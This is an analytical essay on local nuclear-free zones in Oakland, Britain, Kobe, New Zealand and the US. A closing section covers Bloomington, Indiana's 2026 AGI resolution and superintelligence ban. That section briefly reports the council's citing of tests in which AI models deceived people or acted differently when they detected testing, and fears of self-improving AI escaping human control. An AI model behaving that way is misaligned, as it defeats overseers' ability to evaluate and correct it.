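The contract rule mattered again in 2013, in a dispute that had little to do with nuclear weapons. Oakland was using a Department of Homeland Security grant to build the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub for the city and the port. The center's main contractor was Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defense company. The East Bay Express' *Oakland Surveillance Contractor Lied On Official Documents* reconstructed the dispute from city emails that opponents of the center had obtained.

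In its original proposal, SAIC assumed that the city would waive the nuclear-free rule. In January 2013, the city's director of emergency services warned that the city and port could lose $2.9 million in grant money unless they signed a contract by February 1. On February 13, Deborah Barnes, the head of contract compliance, told the director that only the council could grant a waiver. Going to the council would have meant a public hearing, and the director told SAIC that this was "not an option". She asked whether the company could meet the requirement instead.

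SAIC then signed Schedule P, the city's nuclear-free disclosure form, stating under penalty of perjury that it did no nuclear weapons work. The city signed the contract in March. Federal records showed that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the design and testing of US nuclear weapons, had paid the company at least $78 million since 2000. The Defense Department had also paid it more than $2 million in 2012 to support the board that oversees the nuclear stockpile.

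City staff looked into the matter only after a journalist, Ali Winston, discussed SAIC's weapons contracts on the radio in July. Even then they considered asking for a waiver. Barnes described the rule in an email as "a very old policy that many have questioned", and said the city had never needed a waiver before. Her office eventually formally found that SAIC did nuclear weapons work, and the council reopened the contract for the center's second phase to the companies that had bid in 2012.

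Oakland's form, like Takoma Park's certificate, relies on what a company says about itself. The 1992 ordinance also directs the city manager to identify weapons makers from reliable publications and public records. The contracts with SAIC were in public records, but nobody at city hall seems to have looked until the company's work became a public embarrassment.

It is less clear that the ordinance required the city to reject SAIC. Local accounts describe a flat ban on doing business with weapons contractors and attribute it to Measure T, but the court had struck down that measure's contract clause. If the 1992 text still applied unchanged, the city's obligation depended on the type of contract. In a sealed-bid competition, SAIC's competitors would only have had a 5 percent advantage. To buy professional services from SAIC, the city would have had to formally find that it had no reasonable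 alternative or that the alternative cost too much. Staff treated the rule as a prohibition that only the council could lift.

In January 2014, city staff recommended Schneider Electric as the replacement and concluded that it complied with the rule, according to LocalWiki's *Schneider Electric*. In *Domain Awareness Center, Phase 2 Contract Award* (2014), the ACLU of Northern California told the council that Schneider's compliance had caused significant controversy and taken up substantial staff and council time. The ACLU took no position on whether Schneider was the right contractor, but it urged the council not to approve the award because the center itself raised critical civil liberties issues.

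The nuclear-free rule had given opponents of surveillance a way to delay a project they disliked for other reasons. The city seems to have paid less attention to its other suppliers. Oakland Wiki lists several that its contributors regarded as nuclear weapons contractors, including Harris, which supplied police radios; Motorola, which had a $16.7 million radio contract; and Hewlett-Packard, which made the surveillance center's workstations. The exceptions in the 1992 ordinance may have allowed some of these purchases, but none is known to have caused a dispute like the one over SAIC.

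## Britain, Japan, New Zealand and the United States: did local zones change national policy?

Most American zones had little to forbid, and the one that tried to regulate the Navy lost in court. But many campaigners also hoped to influence their national government, and other countries offer better evidence on whether that can work. British councils refused to take part in a national civil defense exercise in 1982, and the government called it off. The Japanese port city of Kobe went fifty years without a visit from an American warship. New Zealand banned nuclear ships by national law in 1987, when most of its people already lived in local zones. The localities' influence in each case depended on whether the national government needed something they controlled or the votes of people they had organized.

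### Manchester and the spread of British zones

The British movement began in the north of England. In July 1980, Leeds passed a resolution expressing concern about the buildup of nuclear weapons. On November 5, Manchester's council called on the national government not to make or position nuclear weapons within the city, and appealed to other councils to make the same call, according to Yorkshire CND's *The Loss of Nuclear Free Local Authorities* (2026). (CND is the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain's main anti-nuclear group.) Manchester City Council now calls Manchester the world's first nuclear-free city, although Japanese communities had made similar declarations decades earlier.

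By the following March, 12 more councils had made similar requests to the government. About 4.6 million people lived in the areas concerned, according to *Nuclear Free Zones* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Yorkshire CND reports that by the end of 1982 more than 150 local governments had declared zones, covering over 60 percent of the people of England, Scotland and Wales. South Yorkshire put up road signs announcing its status. The London School of Economics credits Manchester with prompting hundreds of other European cities to issue declarations.

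The zones did not affect the weapons themselves, because the government kept them on military land and did not need a council's permission. American cruise missiles arrived at the Greenham Common air base in November 1983, five months after the Conservatives won a large majority against a Labour Party that opposed the missiles. Labour controlled most of the nuclear-free councils, so the zones were strongest among voters whose support the government did not need.

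### The exercise that councils refused to join

Civil defense was different because ministers relied on councils to do the work. After a review in 1980, the government expected local authorities to plan for conventional as well as nuclear war, and to be able to carry out the essentials of their plans within 48 hours. It paid 75 percent of approved costs, and councils had to pay the rest.

The government scheduled a national exercise called Hard Rock for September 29 to October 5, 1982, to practice civil and military plans for an attack on Britain. Four county councils had declined to take part by October 1981, according to Hansard (1981). The final list of refusals in Hansard's *Operation Hard Rock* has 19 counties, more than a third of those in England and Wales. It includes all six metropolitan counties, which covered the biggest urban areas outside London. Yorkshire CND counts 20 refusals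 and seven councils that agreed only to limited participation. The twentieth refusal may have been the Greater London Council's, which received a separate invitation.

CND renamed the exercise "Hard Luck". It argued that councils could not cope with tens of millions of deaths, and that pretending otherwise misled the public about the chances of surviving a nuclear war. On July 14, 1982, the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that he was "not satisfied with the state of local planning" and had postponed the exercise (Hansard, 1982), and it never took place.

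Whitelaw's statement did not mention a boycott, but Statewatch's *"Hard Rock" civil defence exercise cancelled* (1991), a summary of the next day's newspapers, attributed the postponement to a boycott by local authorities with CND's support. *"Hard Luck" for "Hard Rock"* (Eames, 2019) also attributed it to growing opposition from anti-nuclear activists.

Jacquelyn Arnold, in a doctoral thesis on British civil defense, agrees that the councils forced the cancellation but adds that money was part of the reason. In 1981–82 councils took up only £620,000 of the £3.3 million on offer for wartime headquarters and other measures. Even councils that supported the policy struggled to pay their share, because the government was also ordering them to cut spending by more than 5 percent. Some of the poor planning that Whitelaw complained about was therefore probably due to lack of money rather than protest.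 But lack of money does not explain why so many councils formally refused, and a national exercise without Manchester, Liverpool, Birmingham, Leeds and Newcastle would have been hard to take seriously.

### How the government responded

Whitelaw had also said in that statement that he was considering changing the regulations. By October 1982 the government had sent councils draft rules that would legally require them to build wartime headquarters and carry out detailed plans, according to Statewatch's *Home Office order councils to implement nuclear war plans* (1991). The government also offered more money. That month Baroness Young, the Conservative leader in the House of Lords, wrote to Whitelaw that full reimbursement would be worth the cost if it improved cooperation, because the government could not risk a repeat of Hard Rock.

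The House of Commons approved the new regulations in October 1983 by 335 votes to 195, and they took effect that December. Councils now had to provide emergency centers, train staff, keep civil defense plans up to date and take part in exercises, according to the Wellcome Collection's *Draft Civil Defence (General Local Authority Functions) Regulations 1983, and related papers*. The government would pay the full cost of some items, including communications equipment and exercises, and 75 percent of others.

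In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Civil Defence*, Alex Carlile, a Liberal, said the rules would require 513 emergency centers at a cost of about £102 million. Michael Ancram, a Scottish Office minister, replied that many centers already existed, usually in the basements of municipal buildings, and that each cost between £10,000 and £30,000 to repair and convert. Ancram promised that no individual employee would have to take part, but said the government had powers to act against a council that ignored its duties. Keith Best, a government supporter, preferred cooperation. He recalled that the government had sent commissioners into Coventry and St. Pancras in the 1950s without much success.

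Councils complied with the regulations less than ministers wanted. Arnold cites an estimate that only 10 percent of local authorities were carrying out their full duties in 1984, and councils still applied for much less grant money than was available. By 1987 some nuclear-free councils had adopted what they called "critical compliance". They drew up the plans the law required, but also commissioned and published studies of what a nuclear attack would do to their area. The government could order councils to make plans, but it had more trouble controlling what they told residents about the plans' chances of working.

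British councils stopped an exercise, delayed a program and made the government pay more for it, but they did not change its defense policy. The civil defense budget rose to £69 million for 1984–85 and reached £80 million in 1985. In 1986 Parliament allowed councils to use civil defense resources for floods and other peacetime disasters, which was closer to what many of them wanted, but Arnold traces that shift to 1972, well before the zones existed.

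British councils have only the powers that Parliament gives them, and Parliament can take those powers back. The Local Government Act 1988 barred councils throughout Great Britain from rejecting contractors because of their involvement in defense or foreign policy, which ruled out purchasing laws like Takoma Park's.

### Kobe and the warships

On March 18, 1975, Kobe's city assembly unanimously resolved to reject visits by nuclear-armed warships. The assembly reasoned that nuclear weapons in the port would alarm citizens and "hamper the normal functioning of the port", according to a translation published by the disarmament campaign Proposition One. To carry out the resolution, the city required any foreign naval vessel to certify that it carried no nuclear weapons, a rule that became known as the Kobe Formula.

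Kobe ran its port, which gave it a power the British councils lacked. It could decide which ships to let in without having to tell any navy what weapons to carry. In an essay published by Proposition One, Japanese campaigners argued that the country's constitution gives local governments a high degree of autonomy, including control of their civil ports.

From 1960 to 1974, 432 US warships entered the port of Kobe, or about 29 a year, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025). None came in the next fifty years. French, Indian and Italian ships complied with Kobe's rule, The Japan Times (2014) reported, but the US Navy refused because its policy was neither to confirm nor deny that a ship had nuclear weapons aboard. An American ship without any could have met the condition, but certifying it would have cast suspicion on the next ship that arrived without a certificate. The rule therefore kept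 out the entire US fleet, even though Kobe had not banned American ships as such.

The rule probably had a downside for Kobe's residents too. After the earthquake of January 1995, which killed more than 6,000 people in and around the city, the United States offered to send Navy ships to help. Japan mostly declined, and The Japan Times cites the rule as part of the reason.

It is harder to find an effect on national policy. Japan's government had already promised in 1967 that it would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Kobe was asking for proof that this promise was being kept, but declassified documents in the Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* show that Japanese governments "willingly overlooked indications" of violations. The national government did not start asking for certificates at other ports, as it would have if Kobe's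 rule had changed national policy.

The United States could also manage without Kobe, since it had large naval bases at Yokosuka and Sasebo. In August 2001 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* visited Himeji, becoming the first US military ship to dock in Kobe's prefecture since 1975, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. cruiser makes rare Himeji visit* (2001). So for 26 years the city's rule seems to have discouraged visits even to neighboring ports that it did not cover. The year before the Himeji visit, the American consul general had begun pressing the issue of Kobe itself, which had been dormant for a quarter of a century. The Japan Times' *Kobe Declaration a thorn in the side of diplomacy* (2001) described the rule as an irritant to the United States and a sensitive subject for Japanese politicians.

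The long absence ended on March 24, 2025, when the minesweeper USS *Warrior* arrived for what the U.S. Navy's *USS Warrior Visits Kobe* (2025) called a scheduled port visit. It came without a certificate, and about 120 people protested at the wharf, according to Japan Press Weekly's *USS 'Warrior' arrives at Kobe wharf in disregard of 'Kobe Formula'* (2025). A minesweeper is unlikely to carry nuclear weapons, which may have made it a convenient ship to send first. If larger warships also enter without certificates, the rule will have little force.

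### New Zealand, from local zones to a national law

Supporters of local zones have their best claim to a national victory in New Zealand. The country was allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty, and its government allowed visits by warships that might carry nuclear weapons. In 1980 the campaigners George Armstrong and Andrew Beyer proposed to make the country nuclear-free one piece at a time. They encouraged people to declare their homes, workplaces and churches nuclear-free, put up a sticker and register with the organizers, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*. Participants could then press their councils to make the same declaration.

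Devonport, home of New Zealand's navy, became the first council zone in March 1981, and Christchurch became the first city zone in 1982. Larry Ross, a former advertising man who had moved from Canada to escape the danger of nuclear war, ran a national campaign from his home in Christchurch. He supplied councils with information and sold stickers and posters to pay for the work. By 1984, New Zealand had 86 local zones, covering 61 percent of the population.

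That June the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, called an early election for July 14. NZHistory, a government history site, attributes the decision largely to Marilyn Waring, a member of Muldoon's own National Party, who had withdrawn her support. She had announced that she would back an opposition bill to make the country nuclear-free, which put the government's small majority at risk. Three of the four main parties campaigned on anti-nuclear policies. Labour, led by David Lange, promised to create a nuclear-free zone and renegotiate ANZUS (*Labour pledges N-free zone, A.N.Z.U.S. renegotiation*), and it won the election.

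The new government turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* in early 1985 because the United States would not say whether it was carrying nuclear weapons. The United States then suspended its defense obligations to New Zealand. In June 1987 Parliament made the policy law, and New Zealand became the first Western-allied state to ban nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered warships by statute, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Aotearoa/New Zealand*. The law does not require a certificate like Kobe's. The prime minister must be satisfied that a visiting warship has no nuclear weapons aboard, but can decide this without an answer from the ship's navy.

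### Whether New Zealand's zones caused the ban

The campaigners believed the zones had made a difference. The Disarmament and Security Centre, which several of them helped to build, calls the zones a source of "significant political pressure at the national level". Maire Leadbeater, who led New Zealand's CND, recalled in New Internationalist's *Challenging Goliath* (1986) that campaigners had urged people to declare even their dogs and boats nuclear-free. According to the article, this "seemed small fry at the time", and people saw it as a clever strategy only later, because it gave activists a manageable goal and made elected councils take a stand.

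Nobody thought the councils could keep a warship out. In 1982 a scientist at the National Radiation Laboratory called the first declarations around Christchurch a "murmur of democratic protest" that meant nothing in practice. The newspaper editorial *A murmur of protest* largely agreed, but said there was no harm in making the point. Stone (2005), in *Rebelling by any means possible*, a history thesis on the New Zealand zones, started out skeptical but came to value the campaigns for the declarations more than the declarations themselves, because campaigning informed the public and strengthened local peace groups. Stone thought the growing number of zones would also have given the movement legitimacy and momentum.

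The order of events suggests that the zones and the national ban had a common cause. Opposition to visits by nuclear-armed ships rose from 32 percent in 1978, three years before the first council acted, to 72 percent in 1983, according to polls cited by the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Labour did not need Devonport's council to suggest the policy, because the party's interest was older still. Norman Kirk's Labour government, elected in 1972, had protested against French nuclear tests and had not invited nuclear-powered American ships, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia.

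Harbor protests were also an important influence. In the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Legal Challenges to Nuclear Weapons from Aotearoa/New Zealand*, the same campaigning organization stressed the roles of opposition to nuclear testing and the people who physically resisted visiting ships. It added that the French bombing of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985 helped to secure the policy. The bombing may have helped the ban last, but it came a year after the election and so can't explain why Labour adopted it.

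Zones also kept spreading after Labour won. They covered 64 percent of the population by October 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A native New Yorker leads New Zealand's antinuclear crusade*, and 72 percent by October 1987, three months after the national law was in place. Some of the later councils were following national policy, so the 72 percent figure overstates how much pressure the zones put on it.

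The zones probably did help before the election. Unlike polls, they showed that residents cared enough to lobby their councils and that local politicians considered the position safe. Politicians in a close election had reason to notice when councils representing three-fifths of the country had taken the same side. But Labour would probably have campaigned against nuclear ships without any local zones, and Waring's revolt in Parliament affected the election's timing more directly than any council did.

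### Local action and Reagan's arms control policy

American zones never had the support of a comparable share of the electorate. There were fewer than 200 at their peak in the 1980s, and many were small. Most studies of American anti-nuclear protest concentrate on the freeze campaign, which asked for something Congress could vote on.

The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the most ambitious claim for that protest in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). He uses government records and interviews with former officials to argue that popular pressure around the world pushed governments, including President Reagan's, toward restraint. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, told him that the administration had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons. McFarlane's account is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to flatter the movement.

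The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf reached a more limited conclusion in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which compared several periods of protest since the 1950s. He found that protest could help bring a reluctant administration into arms negotiations by threatening its election prospects, by changing the balance among factions in Congress, or by supplying ideas that officials already wanted to use. In 1983, for example, moderate members of Congress agreed to vote for the MX missile in return for a more flexible American position in arms talks. They had this leverage partly because so many voters were worried about the arms race.

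David Meyer was more skeptical in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). He argued that the freeze campaign grew because Reagan's policies and careless talk about nuclear war had alienated mainstream arms control experts, who gave the movement money and respectability. Politicians then took up the cause and weakened it. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but many members who supported it later voted for new missiles. Once the administration softened its language and returned to talks, the campaign lost much of its support.

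Other explanations give protest of any kind a smaller role. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed course around January 1984 because he had come to fear an accidental nuclear war. Many historians give Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, most of the credit for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The freeze could still have had some influence if these accounts are right, since Reagan might have both feared war and been glad to please worried voters.

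The nuclear-free zones deserve very little of the credit for the shift in US nuclear policy. When the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on strategic weapons in June 1982, Garrett Park had been a zone for about a month, and hardly any other American town had become one. Only about 33 zones existed when Reagan's tone changed in early 1984. By then the freeze movement had won statewide votes and brought huge crowds to New York. Michael Shuman, the advocate of municipal foreign policy, counted more than 900 local governments that had endorsed the freeze. Zones may have given local groups something to do after the freeze lost momentum, but the movement had its greatest influence on Washington before most zones existed.

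Heidi Hobbs's *City Hall Goes Abroad* (1994) treats the zones as part of a wider turn by American cities toward foreign affairs, alongside divestment from South Africa and sanctuary for Central American refugees. Divestment gave cities a clearer way to influence policy, because cities and states controlled large pension funds. Cities with nuclear-free zones generally controlled nothing the Pentagon needed. Where a zone did threaten its operations, as in Oakland, the federal government sued.

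Civil defense was again the exception. The Reagan administration wanted local governments to help plan the evacuation of cities in a nuclear crisis. Shuman counted 120 local governments that refused, beginning with Cambridge. The Federal Emergency Management Agency abandoned the evacuation plans in the mid-1980s. The refusals were not the only cause, since Congress had been reluctant to fund the plans, but the plans could hardly have worked without local police, schools and buses. This was the closest American equivalent to the cancellation of Hard Rock, and cities did not have to declare themselves nuclear-free to take part.

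### Should cities take part in foreign affairs?

Local action may be improper even if it can work. In "Dateline Main Street", published in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1986–87, Shuman defended local involvement in foreign policy partly as free speech and partly as democratic participation. A city council that passes a resolution is petitioning its national government, as any citizen may. He also thought it unrealistic to insist that the United States speak with one voice abroad, because members of Congress, companies and private groups already dealt with foreigners and freely contradicted the president.

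The legal scholar Peter Spiro argued the opposite in "Taking Foreign Policy Away from the Feds" (1988). He thought local foreign policies intruded on powers the Constitution gave to Washington, and feared they would undermine a coherent national policy. One city could complicate relations with another country, and people elsewhere would share the consequences without being able to vote out its council.

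Best, who supported the ministers, made a similar argument in the British House of Commons debate on civil defense. He said that councils that disliked the law could try to have Parliament change it, but could not change it themselves by ignoring their duties. Earlier in the debate, the Labour member Roland Boyes had defended the councils by saying that voters who thought their area's civil defense was inadequate could replace the people running the council. His argument works when a council's decision affects only its own area, but it is weaker when one county's refusal leaves a neighboring county unable to rehearse its own plans, as some Conservatives complained.

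Richard Bilder, an international lawyer, took a position between Shuman and Spiro in "The Role of States and Cities in Foreign Relations" (1989). He thought that most local activity was harmless or even useful, and that the rest called for some national control. Since Congress and the president could generally decide when a local measure had become a real problem, he saw less reason for courts to strike measures down over harm that was only possible. The compromise is attractive but assumes that Congress will find time to act. Congress never passed a statute on nuclear-free zones, so the matter went to a judge in Oakland.

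Later events offered evidence for both sides. According to Gillman and colleagues, Massachusetts's restrictions on companies that traded with Burma led the European Union to bring a complaint against the United States at the World Trade Organization, the kind of trouble Spiro had predicted. But Gillman and colleagues also suggest that the law may have achieved its main purpose by drawing federal attention to Burma before the Supreme Court struck it down. A local measure can influence the national agenda even if it loses in court, though Congress might have acted on Burma without the Massachusetts law.

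Spiro later changed his mind. In "Foreign Relations Federalism" (1999), he argued that other countries had become better at distinguishing an American state from the national government. They could retaliate against the state responsible, for instance by withholding investment, so the rest of the country no longer had to suffer for its decisions. This argument makes sense for trade disputes but is less reassuring for defense, because an enemy is unlikely to spare a city that opposes nuclear weapons. Best had made the same point sarcastically in 1983, when he congratulated himself on living in nuclear-free Wales and asked whether anyone had told the Kremlin.

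The argument over local foreign policy is easier to settle one measure at a time. The national government can ignore a resolution, so the main objection to one is that it takes up the council's time. Refusing to provide a service has a real effect, but the national government can respond by paying for the service, making it compulsory or providing it some other way. Britain tried the first two. Spiro's early objection is most convincing against rules that pressure outsiders who are not represented among the city's voters.

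### Cities in nuclear politics today

Most cities that work against nuclear weapons now do so through networks. The largest, Mayors for Peace, began in June 1982, when the mayor of Hiroshima, Takeshi Araki, called at the United Nations for cities to work together across borders to abolish nuclear weapons. Yorkshire CND puts its membership at 8,563 cities in 166 countries and regions. A city can join without restricting anyone's business, which helps explain why the network is so much larger than the American zone movement ever was.

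Nuclear Free Local Authorities, the British organization of nuclear-free councils, closed on January 31, 2026. Manchester had helped found it and served as its secretary. The organization depended on subscriptions from councils, and Yorkshire CND blames its closure more on years of cuts to local budgets than on any loss of support. Manchester remains active in Mayors for Peace.

In the United States, mayors of cities with more than 30,000 people act mainly through the US Conference of Mayors. In June 2026, meeting in Long Beach, California, the conference unanimously adopted a resolution urging the country to lead a global effort to halt and reverse the nuclear arms race. Tri-Valley CAREs (2026), a group that monitors the Livermore weapons laboratory, reports that the mayors were responding to the expiry that February of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed weapons.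 They also objected to the cost of new missiles, submarines and bombers when many residents were struggling to afford food and housing.

The resolution calls on Congress to pass two measures with nearly the same title and encourages mayors to join Mayors for Peace, but it does not call on cities to ban weapons work or stop buying from weapons makers. Like the freeze campaign, it relies on persuading the federal government.

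## Bloomington, Indiana, 2023 to 2026: a city council votes to ban superintelligence

The council of Bloomington, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Indiana, also began with an appeal to the federal government, urging it in June 2026 to halt the development of artificial general intelligence. Five months later the council voted to ban superintelligence within the city limits, and Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ban. No other American city or county is known to have passed such a law, so Bloomington's vote is the closest that local government has come to a nuclear-free zone for AI. The nearest precedent is Chicago's ban on nuclear weapons work, which nobody in the city was known to be doing, though Bloomington's council went further by voting to ban a technology that did not yet exist.

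### The resolution of 2023

Council member Dave Rollo sponsored each of the city's measures on the subject. At a council meeting on June 21, 2023, he spoke off the cuff for eight minutes about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but most people mean an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a human. The B Square Bulletin's *If AI is going to kill us all* (2023), the first response in the local press, wryly suggested getting some work out of AI first. It contrasted AGI with AI built for narrow tasks, such as processing the audio of council members' remarks.

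Rollo followed the speech with a resolution. According to the staff memo, Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution 23-13* (2023), it called on officials at all levels of government to learn about AI's existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It also called for a moratorium on AGI until someone could guarantee that it would align with human values and well-being. The text the council considered cited Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had recently left Google, and a TIME article published six days before the debate (Bloomington Common Council, 2023).

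The council discussed the resolution for an hour on July 26, and then Rollo withdrew it. He did so after Indiana University had given its views, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The resolution would have bound nobody, but the university employs AI researchers and may not have wanted its home city to call officially for a halt to part of their field. Harvard's president had similarly intervened in Cambridge in 1983, though against a measure that could have sent people to jail.

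### The resolution of June 2026

When Rollo tried again three years later, he contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers were working on AI for human betterment and safety. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) reported his main argument, that an AI model might repeatedly improve itself in an "intelligence explosion" that no one could control. A few residents also spoke, including Mark Haggerty, who was worried about the harm he thought AI was already doing to democracy.

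The Bloomington Common Council adopted Resolution 2026-10 by nine votes to none on June 10, 2026. The resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomington Common Council, 2026), describes AGI as a system that would "match and then surpass human cognitive abilities in all domains". This is broader than the usual meaning, since a system that surpassed people in every domain would be superintelligent.

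Most of the resolution is a list of reasons. It cites tests in which AI models deceived people or behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested. It quotes the 2023 statement in which leading researchers compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It notes that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 25 percent. The newest item is a news report, then five days old, that Anthropic had called for a global pause on developing the most powerful systems.

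The list contains some mistakes. It presents a March 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as a response to an open letter of October 2025, which it also misdates to September. Rollo probably reused the 2023 resolution and inserted the newer letter ahead of the older reply. The list also gives a 300,000-fold increase in AI "training capabilities" over seven years, but that figure measures the computing power used in training, not what the systems could do. These errors don't affect what the council asked for, but they suggest that nobody checked the argument very closely, which council members have little reason to do when a resolution has no legal force.

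The council urged the federal government to impose a moratorium restricting AGI development unless AGI was guaranteed not to pose an extinction risk, and to seek international agreements on the same terms. It also called on other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness and developing "shared democratic safeguards". The only city employee with a task was the clerk, who had to send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president.

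The condition for lifting the moratorium had changed since 2023, from a guarantee that AGI would align with human values to a guarantee only against extinction. The City of Bloomington's online summary, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still gives the older condition. The new one is narrower but would still be very hard to meet, because the developer of a powerful technology can seldom rule out a disaster completely, so in practice the council was asking for a halt with no clear end.

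The mayor approved the resolution after the clerk presented it on June 16, so her later veto meant that she disagreed with the council about what a city should do, and probably not about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### What the ordinance would have banned

On November 4, 2026, the council passed Ordinance 2026-29 by a vote of 7–0, with two members absent. The ordinance would have prohibited distributing and deploying artificial superintelligence in the city, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The local radio station also reported that the June resolution had directed city officials to analyze existential risks, but the resolution contains no such instruction.

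Rollo described the target as an AI system that acts autonomously, can outperform humans in virtually every cognitive field, and can improve its own underlying technology without continuous human supervision. Sandweiss (2026), in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, quoted the performance standard as "vastly outperforming any human". Because a system must meet all three conditions, a program that beats everyone at chess would not qualify, nor would a highly capable assistant that only its makers could upgrade.

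The condition about self-improvement would have been the easiest to avoid. If an AI rewrote its own code while an employee approved each change, the company could argue that a human was supervising it continuously, even if the employee no longer understood the changes. The word "vastly" is also hard to apply, because there is no accepted test for when a system qualifies. A narrow definition reassures people who use today's AI, but it gives a company more ways to argue that its system falls outside the ban.

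*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a federal bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, makes the opposite choice. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, whether or not the system improves itself. It would also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The best current models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, whereas Rollo said the technology in his ordinance "hasn't yet arrived".

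The federal bill would also ban developing superintelligence, while Bloomington's ordinance covered distributing and deploying it. Leaving out development made sense in a university town because it avoided most of the academic freedom objection that Harvard's president had raised against the Cambridge act, which banned research. But it fits poorly with Rollo's own argument. If an AI might improve itself beyond anyone's control, it could become dangerous in the laboratory, before the company offered it to anybody. A ban on deployment would then apply too late, unless courts treated switching the system on as deploying it.

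### Who would have been liable

A nuclear weapons laboratory occupies a physical site, but a company in California can sell an AI service to people in Bloomington without employing anyone in Indiana. A ban that applied only to companies in the city would therefore have applied to almost nobody. The ordinance seems to have covered outsiders too. According to *美国布卢明顿市政府禁止使用人工智能* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, offenders did not have to be in Bloomington, as long as their actions enabled an AI agent to operate on local networks.

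Sputnik is a weak source for the ordinance, since it reported that the city had banned AI in every form. But other coverage supports the point about outside services. An article on the conservative site RedState, *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (Smith, 2026), described a ban that included access through browsers and apps.

The ordinance apparently did not restrict ordinary users. Before the final vote, the council adopted several amendments, partly to narrow the ordinance and partly to answer concerns that it could affect people who use AI tools. The Russian news site Life.ru reported afterwards, in *В американском Блумингтоне вводят запрет искусственного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), that the restrictions did not apply to them. The two accounts are consistent if the ban applied to companies providing access and not to residents using the tools.

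The city could have sought civil penalties or referred a violation to the Monroe County prosecutor. Sputnik put the fine at $2,500 a day, the most that Indiana's home rule statute allows for a first violation of most city ordinances. At that rate, a year of violations would cost $912,500, a serious sum for a local startup but a trivial one for a company rich enough to build superintelligence. The statute also bars cities from punishing ordinance violations with jail, so the threat was weaker than in Chicago, whose ban carried jail time. The prosecutor would probably have had to show that the company had also broken a state law.

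### The 95 percent condition

Sputnik also reported that repealing the ban would require a scientific consensus that the technology was 99.9999 percent safe, and the consent of 95 percent of the city's people. These thresholds seem to be numerical versions of the conditions in the October 2025 open letter cited in the June resolution. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

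The figures are too specific to be a reporter's mistake, so they probably come from some version of the ordinance. Whether they were in the version the council passed is less certain. Sputnik attributed them to the passed law, but it may have used the text Rollo introduced, before the amendments. They also fit poorly with WBIW's description of the ban as a temporary measure to fill a gap in state and federal law.

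The condition would have been almost impossible to meet. A failure rate of one in a million means little unless the law states whether it applies to each use, each year or each system, and scientists could not estimate any of these rates for a technology that nobody had built. As for public consent, support for a nuclear-free zone reached only 84 percent even in tiny Garrett Park. Indiana cities also have no general power to hold elections on their ordinances.

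The clause might not have lasted anyway. A city council can ordinarily repeal an ordinance by passing another, and it generally can't prevent a later council from doing so. The 95 percent figure would mainly have shown how dangerous the sponsors thought the technology was, and it was easy for critics to attack.

### Who helped to write it, and whether other cities have followed

WBIW reported that Rollo consulted "industry experts" on the drafting but did not name them. RedState tagged its article with the name of a group called the Safe AI Forever Institute, but the tag does not show that the group helped write the ordinance. If a national organization did help, residents would have good reason to want to know, just as Cambridge's voters had reason to know that out-of-state weapons companies were paying for the campaign against their referendum.

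Local leaders hoped that Bloomington's action would lead other cities, and eventually state and federal lawmakers, to adopt similar standards. A single city's ban could not protect its residents from a superintelligence released elsewhere, just as a nuclear-free zone could not protect a town from fallout.

No other American city or county appears to have adopted a resolution or ordinance on superintelligence or existential risk from AI. The local measures that have spread concern data centers, which councils can regulate through their ordinary control over land use. No one appears to be offering cities a model text based on Bloomington's. The nuclear-free zones had more help, from the freeze campaign's local groups and later from Nuclear Free America, and drafters in different cities apparently shared wording.

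The idea may still spread. Garrett Park voted in May 1982, and 19 months later campaigners counted about 33 zones. Bloomington's June resolution is only six months old. But the early zones spread while a mass movement was already drawing people to the cause, and a lone council member warning of a hypothetical threat has a harder time persuading other cities.

### Mockery and misreading

The ban drew ridicule within days, and Indiana Public Media used the word "mocked" in its headline. The ban was easy to mock because a council that decides when to close a street to cars had voted to forbid a machine smarter than all of humanity. RedState's complaint was about enforcement, and it used its headline to dare the city to try.

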